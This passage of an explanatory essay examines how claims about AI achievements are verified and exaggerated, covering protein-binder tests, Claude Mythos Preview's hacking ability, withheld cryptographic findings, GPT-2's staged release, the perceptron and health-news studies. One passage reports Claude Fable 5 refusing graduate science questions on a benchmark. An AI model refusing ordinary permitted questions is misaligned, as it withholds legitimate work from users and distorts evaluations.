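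Mestre's team had also used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had given it unpublished information. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, notes that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work. Mestre worried that the company had trained later models on what the team typed. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and did not let its biologists see them. Two weeks earlier, mathematicians who used OpenAI's products had raised a similar worry about the Navier–Stokes proof.

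In the first part of its reply, Anthropic answers a different question. If Mestre's account is right, someone else had made the observation before Claude, though Anthropic was the first to publish it. Anthropic could not have learned this from the literature, but it could have asked specialists before the announcement.

On the more serious question, the published evidence favours Anthropic but does not settle the matter. Yoon and colleagues report that session records show Claude spotting the repeats in the DNA itself, which they traced to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. A model could do this with no knowledge of Mestre's work. But the records cannot rule out that something in training made Claude more likely to look there, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data. Mestre's claim also helps Anthropic in one way, because the pattern is less likely to be a mistake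 if two teams found it independently.

### Designed proteins that outside laboratories tested

Five weeks before the ART announcement, Anthropic published a result with much better experimental support. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test of whether two Claude models could design *binders*, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein and blocking or activating it.

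Anthropic gave the models a long prompt, internet access, publicly available protein-design programs and thousands of hours on powerful chips. Claude chose where on each target the proteins should attach, ran the design programs, and selected the designs to submit, normally 30 per target in each run. Anthropic's staff approved access requests and kept the computers running but gave no scientific guidance after the start. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and measured whether they attached to their targets.

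Laboratory tests confirmed that 354 of 1,320 designs bound their targets, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. Between 23% and 35% of the designs worked, depending on the model and how it was run, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic gives as typical. That comparison is rough because success depends heavily on the target, and rates across Anthropic's targets ranged from 0% to 90%. The target RBX1 allows a better comparison because Adaptyv had held a public competition for it. In Claude's best run, 40% of the RBX1 designs worked, against 3.7% of the competitors' designs, and Claude's top design bound more tightly than the competition winner.

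Anthropic was also unusually clear about how many targets it tried. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein with few places to attach to, was a confirmed success. A footnote disclosed that Anthropic had started with 16 targets and dropped one because the protein clumped and gave inconclusive data. Counting that target as a failure would change the result only from 14 of 15 to 14 of 16.

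Adaptyv sells laboratory tests and presented the campaign as a case study alongside Anthropic, so it is not a neutral judge of Claude's "expert level skill". But an outside company took the measurements, the designs could have failed the tests, and the two companies released the protein sequences and data for others to check. Most of the crystals on GNoME's list were not tested in this way.

The 14 targets include some with weak binders and some with strong ones. Chemists measure binding strength by the *dissociation constant*, *K*, the concentration of free binder at which half of the target molecules have a binder attached. At a free concentration *C*, the binder occupies a share *C*/(*C* + *K*) of the target.

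| Strength of the binder | *K* | Share of target occupied at 10 nanomolar |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 1 nanomolar | 91% |
| Anthropic's limit for "high-affinity" | 10 nanomolar | 50% |
| Weak | 1,000 nanomolar | 1% |

Claude produced high-affinity binders for at least six targets. Claude's three binders for BBF-14, an artificial protein, were much weaker, some near the bottom row of the table. A weak binder would need a far higher dose to have the same effect, which usually means more side effects and a higher cost.

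A protein that binds strongly to its target is still far from being a medicine. One of the targets was TNFα, a protein that causes inflammation and that the arthritis drug Humira blocks. Opus 4.8, the less capable of the two models overall, designed proteins that attach to the human, monkey and mouse versions of TNFα. Attaching to all three will help with animal studies, but a protein can attach to TNFα without blocking it. A drug must also survive in the body, reach the right tissue, leave other proteins alone, avoid provoking an immune reaction, and then help patients in clinical trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

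Anthropic wrote that designing a strong binder is "just the first step" towards even standard kinds of drug, and that small proteins like these are not a standard kind. It also planned further experiments to confirm its success rates and measurements of binding strength. The tests support a claim that Claude can do design work in a day or two of computing that has often taken specialists weeks. They do not measure how much sooner a patient would get a medicine, because most of the time and failures in drug development come after the design stage.

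## Claims whose evidence is withheld for safety

Anthropic published its protein data, but companies sometimes withhold a system or a finding because they consider it too dangerous to release. That may be responsible, but it leaves readers without the evidence they need to judge the claim. It also makes the system sound powerful, because people assume a company wouldn't withhold something harmless.

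A restriction by itself is weaker evidence that a system is dangerous if companies often restrict ordinary systems too, out of caution or for publicity. Suppose a reader thinks a new system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that companies restrict 90% of dangerous systems and 30% of ordinary ones. With these invented numbers, news of a restriction should raise the reader's estimate only to 43%.

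### GPT-2 in 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version of it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam.

The post was fairly candid. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and accepted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It disclosed that its staff had chosen the printed samples by hand, that about half of the model's attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, and that the model could do badly on technical ones. The post gave evidence about the quality of the text, but the harm was a forecast, because OpenAI had not tested whether GPT-2 would make a disinformation campaign more effective.

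Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that academic language researchers reacted largely negatively, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention. In a tweet reproduced by Packt Hub, the AI researcher Mark Riedl called GPT-2 "good work" but thought that withholding it inflated its importance and prevented replication. These objections partly conflict, because if the model was nothing special, other laboratories could soon build their own and check the claims that way. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

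In May, OpenAI adopted what it called a *staged release*, publishing larger versions over time while selected partners studied the largest ones. Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the models' text was. The sizes below are in parameters, the numbers that a network learns.

| Released in 2019 | Size of the model | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not given |
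| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The small difference between the last two versions of GPT-2 made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Other groups had also published larger models by then, so there was less to gain from holding it back. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It added that it could not be aware of every threat.

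This outcome doesn't settle the argument, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. GPT-2 may have been too incoherent to do much harm, the nine-month delay may have given people time to prepare, or some misuse may have gone unnoticed. After the full release, outsiders could count the model's failures, which settled how good its text was.

### Claude Mythos Preview

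On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations but did not release it to the public. The company said the model was much better than its predecessors at finding weaknesses in software and working out how to exploit them. The organisations were to use it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for its models as part of the programme.

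In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted an expert who thought the announcement "smells overhyped". The expert objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model and did not know the test conditions or how much people had helped, but did not doubt all of the results. Marcus took the danger seriously and pointed out that an AI does not have to be AGI to cause harm. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin responded to critics who found his video about the model too alarmist. He gave them a 50/50 chance of being right.

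Some outsiders could evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It called the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly, with the clearest gains in simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

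In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence for each of Anthropic's two claims separately. To measure how well models exploit known flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single scale, as it does for its general Capabilities Index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). This is good evidence of a jump, but the size of the jump is uncertain, and some of the scores came from Anthropic's own tests.

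The review also explained why some sceptics had thought GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early internal version that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April, and several benchmarks were too easy to show a difference between the two companies' models.

The evidence about finding new flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. AISLE, a start-up, said that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large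 program.

Mythos Preview did less well on curl, widely used software that other AI tools had already searched. Of its five reports, one identified a minor flaw and four were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI took this as a sign that those tools were already very good. It concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, and that the model's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. The four false alarms on curl count against the first advantage, although curl's maintainers thought that number was low.

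In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz did not consider the model a break in the trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models, but he still thought AI had crossed a dangerous threshold. This is compatible with Epoch AI's results, since steady progress can produce a dangerous model. Epoch AI also rejected the idea that the model's abilities were "just 'hype'" and expected that a wide release would force companies to repair flaws much faster, though the benchmarks cannot confirm that forecast.

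According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to limit GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, while both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public.

### Unnamed weaknesses in cryptography

A security finding is much easier to check when the company can publish it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks, neither of which affected systems in use. As *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, anyone could verify one by running the code for a few hours against a weakened version of its target. The other was harder to verify because, even with a Lean proof, experts would have to check the formal statement.

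On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US *post-quantum* standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Readers could not check the warning or the reassurance, because both depended on unpublished work.

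The statement followed several days of confusion. On December 2, three US government offices, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks the same day to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum methods. Both messages can be right, because replacing encryption takes years and adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. But people had to guess how worried to be. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), outside experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported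 that cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

The NSA had told operators which kinds of encryption to look for. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, inferred from that list a break in elliptic-curve systems, which protect much of today's internet traffic. He thought the problem was "real and important" but the panic was unwarranted. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understood that the people who knew the details were sworn to secrecy, but argued that cryptographers should be briefed and free to talk, because speculation could push organisations into hasty upgrades that shut down important systems.

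The best public evidence came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. On December 3, two days before the companies' statement, he told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the agency had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say who had made the discovery. The companies later wrote that the US government's December 2 announcement referred to their findings, so he very probably meant the same work. It is less clear whether British cryptographers had checked the mathematics themselves or relied on an American assessment. He also spoke of one discovery, whereas the companies described separate findings, so his confirmation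 may not cover everything they found.

### Substitutes for published evidence

A company that cannot publish its evidence can show it in confidence to a competent outside reviewer. This can establish that the claim survived expert scrutiny, especially if the reviewer ran new tests, as the AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview. Other people still cannot check the reviewer's reasoning, and the reviewer may depend on the company. For staged releases, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral party decide who gets early access, since testers might otherwise fear losing it if they report unflattering results. For the same reason, praise from Project Glasswing's partners is weaker evidence.

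A company can also publish a *fingerprint* of the document it is withholding. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard program, called a hash function, computes from the file. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly recover the document from its string or construct a second document that matches. When the company later releases the document, anyone can run the same program on it and check whether the two strings match.

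A match proves that the document existed, word for word, when the company published the fingerprint. This would help settle disputes over who found something first, or whether a company quietly improved its claim afterwards. But a match is no evidence that the document is correct, because a false proof has a fingerprint too. A company could also publish fingerprints of ten different predictions and later reveal only the one that came true, so readers need to know how many it published. If the document is very short, such as the name of an algorithm, an outsider could identify it by fingerprinting the name of every well-known algorithm and looking for a match. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this. Anthropic and OpenAI included no fingerprint in their joint statement.

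Delayed disclosure eventually allows a full check, as it did with GPT-2, but until then readers have only a promise. The promise is worth more if it comes with a date or a condition, such as the release of a software fix, but the joint statement gave neither. There is also no standard waiting time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that serious research into a model's social effects can take weeks, months or years. The company may also lose control of the date. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and someone leaked the model 12 days later. In cryptography, publishing an attack carries some risk even after everyone has switched to new methods, because it could help adversaries read old messages they have stored.

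Finally, the announcer can take a step that would waste money if the claim were false. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. This is evidence that they believe their findings, though they could still be mistaken. In the invented example of the restricted system, suppose such a step cost so much that companies would take it for only 5% of ordinary systems instead of 30%. The reader's estimate of the danger should then rise to 82% instead of 43%.

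This works only if the cost is real. Both companies would have had to make the switch eventually, so their only extra expense is from doing it sooner. Anthropic's $100 million in credits were for its own product, so they cost the company less than their face value and may win it customers. Governments' actions after seeing the evidence are also informative, since governments are not selling the models. According to a commentary that Schneier quotes, the NSA accepted a widely available combination of old and new encryption that it had always advised against, apparently to save time. Britain's agency called its existing deadlines compulsory but did not bring them forward, and the most important British systems still have until the end of 2030 to switch.

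## How claims grow between the laboratory and the public

Most people never read an AI announcement, only a news story, headline or shared post about it. Each is usually shorter than its source, and the conditions attached to a result are easy to cut. Some also claim abilities that nobody has tested.

### The perceptron in 1958

On July 7, 1958, the US Navy's research office held a press conference in Washington to present the *perceptron*, an early neural network. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, had designed it to recognise shapes.

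In a simple version of the perceptron, light sensors connect at random to two groups of units, one for each possible answer, and the machine gives the answer whose group sends the stronger total signal. When the experimenter shows it a square and sets the answer to "square", the active units in the "square" group gain strength, so the machine becomes more likely to give that answer to similar pictures. In *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton*, Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that with 100 units in each group and 100 training examples of each shape, the perceptron would be right about 85% of the time on squares and circles picked at random, compared with 50% for guessing.

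Nobody had built the machine yet, so Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM 704, a general-purpose computer. According to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*, he trained it to tell whether a black dot was on the left or right side of a card, by showing it many cards together with the correct answers.

The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) disclosed that the results came from simulations and that a pilot machine was about a year away, but it described what the simulations had shown much less carefully. *The machine that learned too early* (2026) reproduces the New York Times report of July 8, and Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes a second Times headline from five days later.

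| Stage | Claim | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt's calculation | After training, about 85% of squares and circles correct | |
| The Navy's newsletter | Rosenblatt has "demonstrated and proven" the concept of a machine that identifies its surroundings "without any human training or control" | The error rate and the trainer are missing |
| Rosenblatt's remarks to reporters | In principle, people could build brains that reproduce themselves on an assembly line and are conscious | New abilities appear that no experiment had tested |
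| The Times report | The Navy expects the computer to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence" | A possibility in principle has become an expectation |
| The later Times headline | "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" | The simulation and the simple task are missing |

Journalists share the blame with Rosenblatt, whose own article also uses the phrase "without any human training or control" in its opening paragraph. Later in the article, he admitted that the late 1957 version of the perceptron "could not spontaneously form meaningful classes". Without an experimenter to guide it, it ended up giving the same answer to everything. The Navy also credited its simulations with spontaneous learning, so the phrase may fit a later version better, but it does not fit the training that Guinness describes. The first Times headline, "New Navy Device Learns by Doing",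 was more accurate than the report beneath it. On its page for a history of the machine, Open Book Collective blames the perceptron's financial supporters, the press and its inventor for overselling it.

Sorting cards by the position of a dot was almost no evidence for the forecast, although part of it eventually came true. Much larger neural networks can now recognize images and produce speech and text.

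### Health news and its press releases

The perceptron is one case, and people remember it because the forecast was so extravagant. The best evidence from a larger sample comes from medicine. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the research papers they described and 668 resulting news stories. The team looked for three kinds of exaggeration relative to the paper: more direct advice, stronger causal claims when the study had found only a correlation, and more readiness to apply results from animals or cells to people.

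| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases with it | News exaggerated when the release was | News exaggerated when the release was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Applied to the number of stories in each group, these rates imply that roughly 70% to 85% of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated press release. Sumner and colleagues concluded that most of the responsibility lay with the scientists, who normally approve the releases.

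The study does not prove that exaggerated releases cause exaggerated news. Suppose researchers find that people who eat more chocolate have fewer strokes. A press officer and a journalist might each turn this into "chocolate prevents strokes" without either copying the other, because people easily misread the finding that way. Sumner and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, though they thought copying was likely because press releases are the main source of science news. The comparison also treats the paper as correct, so it misses any exaggeration in the paper and might count a justified statement as exaggerated if the paper was too cautious.

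Several of the same researchers later ran an experiment, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases before publication. For 144 of these, chosen at random, the team checked whether the headline and main claim matched the strength of the evidence and suggested changes where they did not. News headlines then matched the evidence in 56% of cases, against 52% for the other releases, a small but statistically significant improvement. The main claims in the news stories matched the evidence in 62% and 60% of cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

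The trial could have missed a larger effect because many of the other releases were already suitably cautious and the press offices turned down 24 of the 59 suggested changes to main claims. When Adams and colleagues instead sorted the releases by their final wording, headlines matched the evidence in 60% of cases after a well-matched release and in 32% after a poorly matched one. But the press offices had partly chosen that wording themselves, so this comparison has the same weakness as the 2014 study. Together, the results suggest that the wording of a release affects headlines, but they do not show by how much.

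Neither study found that more cautious releases got less news coverage. In 2011, between 50% and 59% of releases with exaggerated claims got coverage, compared with 43% to 52% of the others, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In the trial, 55% of releases got coverage whether or not the team had suggested claims that better matched the evidence.

### News about AI

Nobody appears to have traced a large sample of AI papers through their press releases to the news in this way. Health research may also be a poor guide, because an AI company often writes the paper, the blog post and the executives' talking points itself, and may release them all before outside reviewers see the work.

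*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), the closest recent study, analysed 208 articles about AI that three leading US newspapers published between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. The topics probably explain part of the gap, since a story about a new product is more likely to quote its maker than a story about police surveillance is. Some journalists supplied the criticism themselves. In The New York Times, 38% of articles that quoted only interested parties were still mainly negative, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal.

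Vicsek and colleagues found that most articles contained no grandiose claims, and that complaints about AI falling short were more common than hype. Where hype appeared, it was often in one or two sentences connected to people in the industry. *Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes similar results from newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023. João Magalhães, one of the researchers, still criticised journalists for presenting AI as inevitable, which he thought served the interests of big technology companies.

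The publicity for the Vicsek study is a small example of a growing claim. The researchers counted how newspapers described AI, but did not measure how the articles affected readers, investors or the technology. Yet the press release from the lead author's university, Corvinus University of Budapest, is titled *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future as much as the technology itself* (2026). That title claims both that media coverage has an effect and how large the effect is. The website theGeek repeated the claim in a headline, softened to "almost as much". The study does discuss other scholars' argument that expectations influence technology by attracting investment, but a count of newspaper articles cannot test that argument.

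Exaggeration can also start in research papers. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) counted words that stress qualities such as novelty, importance and scale in the abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. These words rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. This is evidence of a change in style, but a word count doesn't measure whether a result deserved to be called important, and AI made a great deal of progress in those years.

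Many readers now get summaries of research from chatbots. Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings* reports on 4,900 chatbot summaries of scientific papers. The chatbots were nearly five times as likely as human experts to generalise beyond what the paper supported, for example by changing "was effective in this study" to "is effective". Asking them to be accurate made them overgeneralise more. Newer models may behave differently, but the test shows that a claim can become exaggerated even when nobody involved is trying to promote it.

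### How far corrections travel

An economist's praise for the GPT-2 interview got about 75 times as many retweets as his correction. Marcus took this as evidence that "triumphant but misleading news travels faster than more sober news".

This pair of tweets is weak evidence for a general rule, because both came from one person and the retweets were counted within days. Retweets do not measure how many people saw each message or what they believed afterwards. One retweet by somebody with a million followers can reach more people than 75 retweets by people with a hundred followers each. A correction also needs to reach only the people who saw the mistake. A better study would find those people and ask what they now believe.

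Marcus guessed that the ratio was similar for another story, about a neural network that reportedly solved the *three-body problem* 100 million times faster than other methods. The problem is to predict how three objects move under one another's gravity. The network only approximated the answer, and only in a simplified case where all three objects had the same mass. Marcus and Ernest Davis published a detailed critique, which got a good deal of attention.

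A correction can spread widely if it makes a good story itself, as when Thomas Bloom objected to OpenAI's posts about Erdős problems in October 2025. Routine corrections, such as a changed figure in a table, do not have that advantage.

### Who benefits from a bigger claim

Attention helps companies attract customers, investors and staff. Axios' *The public relations field grapples with AI* (2023) reported that journalists were three times as likely to answer a pitch if it mentioned "generative AI", and that use of the term in press releases had risen by 1,350% in a year. This is consistent with the health studies, because mentioning a fashionable subject may attract journalists even if exaggerating a result does not. Companies may also exaggerate to attract investors, whom those studies did not cover.

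Researchers compete for grants, jobs and citations. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, argue that AI papers win money and influence by promising benefits to society, and that nobody holds the researchers to account if the benefits never arrive. One of their examples is a 2014 paper that described face recognition as "closely approaching human-level performance". They discuss it alongside the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a face recognition error. The error shows why a score on a research dataset is not enough to justify using the technology to make arrests, although a single error by a different system does not refute the 2014 paper.

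Journalists work under time pressure and need readers, and Marcus observed that readers love stories of revolution and are bored by small advances. Journalists also depend on companies for news. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes 2018 research that found nearly 60% of British articles about AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

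Critics also have incentives to exaggerate, since a frightening warning can sell a book or win a grant just as a promise can. In 2021, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the term *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts an inflated claim in order to attack it. For example, if a company boasts that its advertising software can control what people want, a critic may denounce that power without asking whether the software has it. The company might even welcome the criticism, because it supports the company's claim that the product works.

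Criticism of AI is criti-hype only when the critic has taken the claimed ability on trust. Kou and colleagues apply the term to criticism of the harm done by AI that works "too well", and object that AI often fails at basic tasks. But some harmful abilities are real. People who warned about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking agreed with Anthropic that the model was powerful, but that did not make their warnings criti-hype, because Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

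Marcus compared exaggeration about AI to overfishing. Each laboratory gains from its own exaggeration, but if the public and investors eventually feel cheated, funding collapses for everyone. This had happened to AI in the 1970s, and in 2019 he warned that it could happen again. Investment has instead grown enormously, largely because the systems improved. Companies have therefore had little reason so far to fear that exaggeration would cause a collapse.

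### What US law forbids

The law gives companies a more direct reason to be careful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, judges an advertisement by its *net impression*, the overall message a reasonable consumer would take from it. A company can therefore break the law using only true sentences, if together they mislead customers about something that would matter to their decision. A footnote that few people notice does not correct a misleading headline. The company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it, so being proved right later is not a defence.

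In September 2024, the FTC announced a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In April 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the tool was only 53% accurate in independent tests on general text, little better than chance. Workado had offered the tool for all kinds of writing, but its model was trained mainly on academic work.

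In December 2025, the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. The Rytr case was about customers using the tool to write fake reviews, not false claims about what it could do, so the cancellation does not necessarily mean the FTC is retreating from policing exaggeration.

In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a total of $400,000 over false statements about their use of AI. Delphia had said it used its clients' data to make investment predictions, but the SEC found that it had not. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about an AI system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but most orders still required human help.

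In the most serious of these cases, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025, and the SEC filed a parallel civil suit. Nate let people buy from almost any online shop with one tap. Saniger had raised more than $40 million after telling investors that AI completed the purchases without human help, except in unusual cases. Prosecutors alleged that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines had typed in the orders by hand.

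Nate's customers may have received what they ordered, but the alleged deception mattered to investors because software can handle a million more orders at little extra cost, while a call centre has to hire more people. Facebook's assistant M also relied on people, but Facebook said so. A fraud charge is not proof, and prosecutors have to show intent, which the FTC does not have to do when it challenges a misleading advertisement.

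Much of the chain falls outside these laws. Advertising law does not normally apply to independent news reports or scientific papers, and courts tend to excuse vague boasts that no test could disprove. A listed company sued by investors over a forecast can also usually defend itself by showing that it labelled the statement as a forecast and gave specific warnings about what might go wrong.

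## Whether overstatement is systematic

Companies, researchers and journalists can all gain from making larger claims, but that does not show how often they overstate results. In a 2019 essay in The Gradient, Marcus wrote that for every transistor or Internet that people underrated at first, there are "thousands or tens of thousands" of minor results that the media overreported. The essay gives about a dozen examples but no overall count.

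Overstatement is *systematic* if most errors in announcements exaggerate what was achieved, whatever their cause. A few striking cases cannot establish this.

### What a fair test would need

Researchers would have to start with a list of announcements chosen without regard to how the claims turned out, which is feasible. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a paper on programming tests, surveys the main model releases of six large developers between October 21, 2025 and October 21, 2026, and finds 39 that reported at least one public coding benchmark. Twelve came from OpenAI and eleven from Anthropic, so any result from this list would depend heavily on those two companies.

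The researchers would then write down one claim from each announcement before looking at later evidence, because someone who knows the outcome can interpret the claim to fit it. In *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026), language models used to extract claims missed some that people had marked and merged others. Implied claims are harder still to record, since someone has to ask a sample of readers what they concluded from the announcement.

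Each claim also needs a later independent test. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) notes that most scores for the leading models come from the companies that developed them, and that outside checks follow weeks or months later. Some outside checks are only partly independent. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement and disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its report.

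An outside test can also understate a model's ability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% when an older model answered the questions Fable 5 refused. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score fell to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Anyone who took the lower figure as a measure of scientific knowledge would wrongly accuse Anthropic of greatly exaggerating.

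Finally, the researchers would count errors in both directions. If 20 of the 39 releases contained an error and either direction was equally likely, at least 15 of the 20 would err in the same direction only about 4% of the time. Even with a full year of releases, the researchers could therefore detect only a strong tendency.

A list of famous failures cannot replace this work, as an invented example shows. Two industries each make 100 announcements. Half of the overstated ones become famous, because broken promises make good stories, but only one in twenty of the understated ones do.

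| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated | 20 | 60 |
| About right | 60 | 20 |
| Understated | 20 | 20 |
| Famous overstatements | 10 | 30 |
| Famous understatements | 1 | 1 |

In Industry A the errors balance exactly, but the famous cases include ten overstatements for every understatement. A critic could find ten overstatements in either industry and write much the same essay about both industries. A company that lists only those of its predictions that came true misleads readers in the same way.

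### Audits that come close

No study appears to have checked many AI announcements for both overstatement and understatement. Oh's work on fragile rankings and the BMJ review of medical AI by Nagendran and colleagues looked only for claims that were too strong, and Epoch AI's review of Claude Mythos Preview covered a single model.

The audit closest in method covers only one kind of claim. Developers often compress a language model to run on cheaper hardware, then announce that it performs as well as the original. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) registered its rules in advance and collected 17 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. Sixteen met the rules. None came with a threshold for equivalence stated in advance, or with the model's answers to the individual questions behind the claim.

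In one of Singh's own experiments, two compressed versions of the same model scored within 0.58 percentage points of each other on 1,000 school arithmetic problems. But on 17.66% of the problems, only one version was right, and these differences nearly cancelled out. A test needs about 6.18*p*/*m*² questions to have an 80% chance of confirming that two equally accurate versions are within *m* of each other, where *p* is the share of questions that only one version gets right. With the experiment's *p* and a margin of two percentage points, that is about 2,730 questions, nearly three times as many as the test contained.

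Singh calls none of the 16 claims false. The audit found that a whole group of claims lacked adequate evidence, but it did not measure how many were wrong or whether the wrong ones overstated or understated what was achieved.

Two statistical studies looked for signs of selective reporting and found none. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated ability on nine benchmarks for which leading companies had published scores and ten for which they had not. If companies trained for certain tests, or published only flattering results, their models should look better on the first group. The difference was not statistically significant, although with so few benchmarks the study could have missed a modest effect. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) examined 1,122 cases in which researchers proposed an AI method to replace an older one. The researchers were no more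 likely to report computing costs when the AI had performed better (*p* = 0.814).

*GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have reported lower scores than the model's maker did on some benchmarks. These cases show that overstatement occurs, but not how often.

### Academic papers lag behind the models

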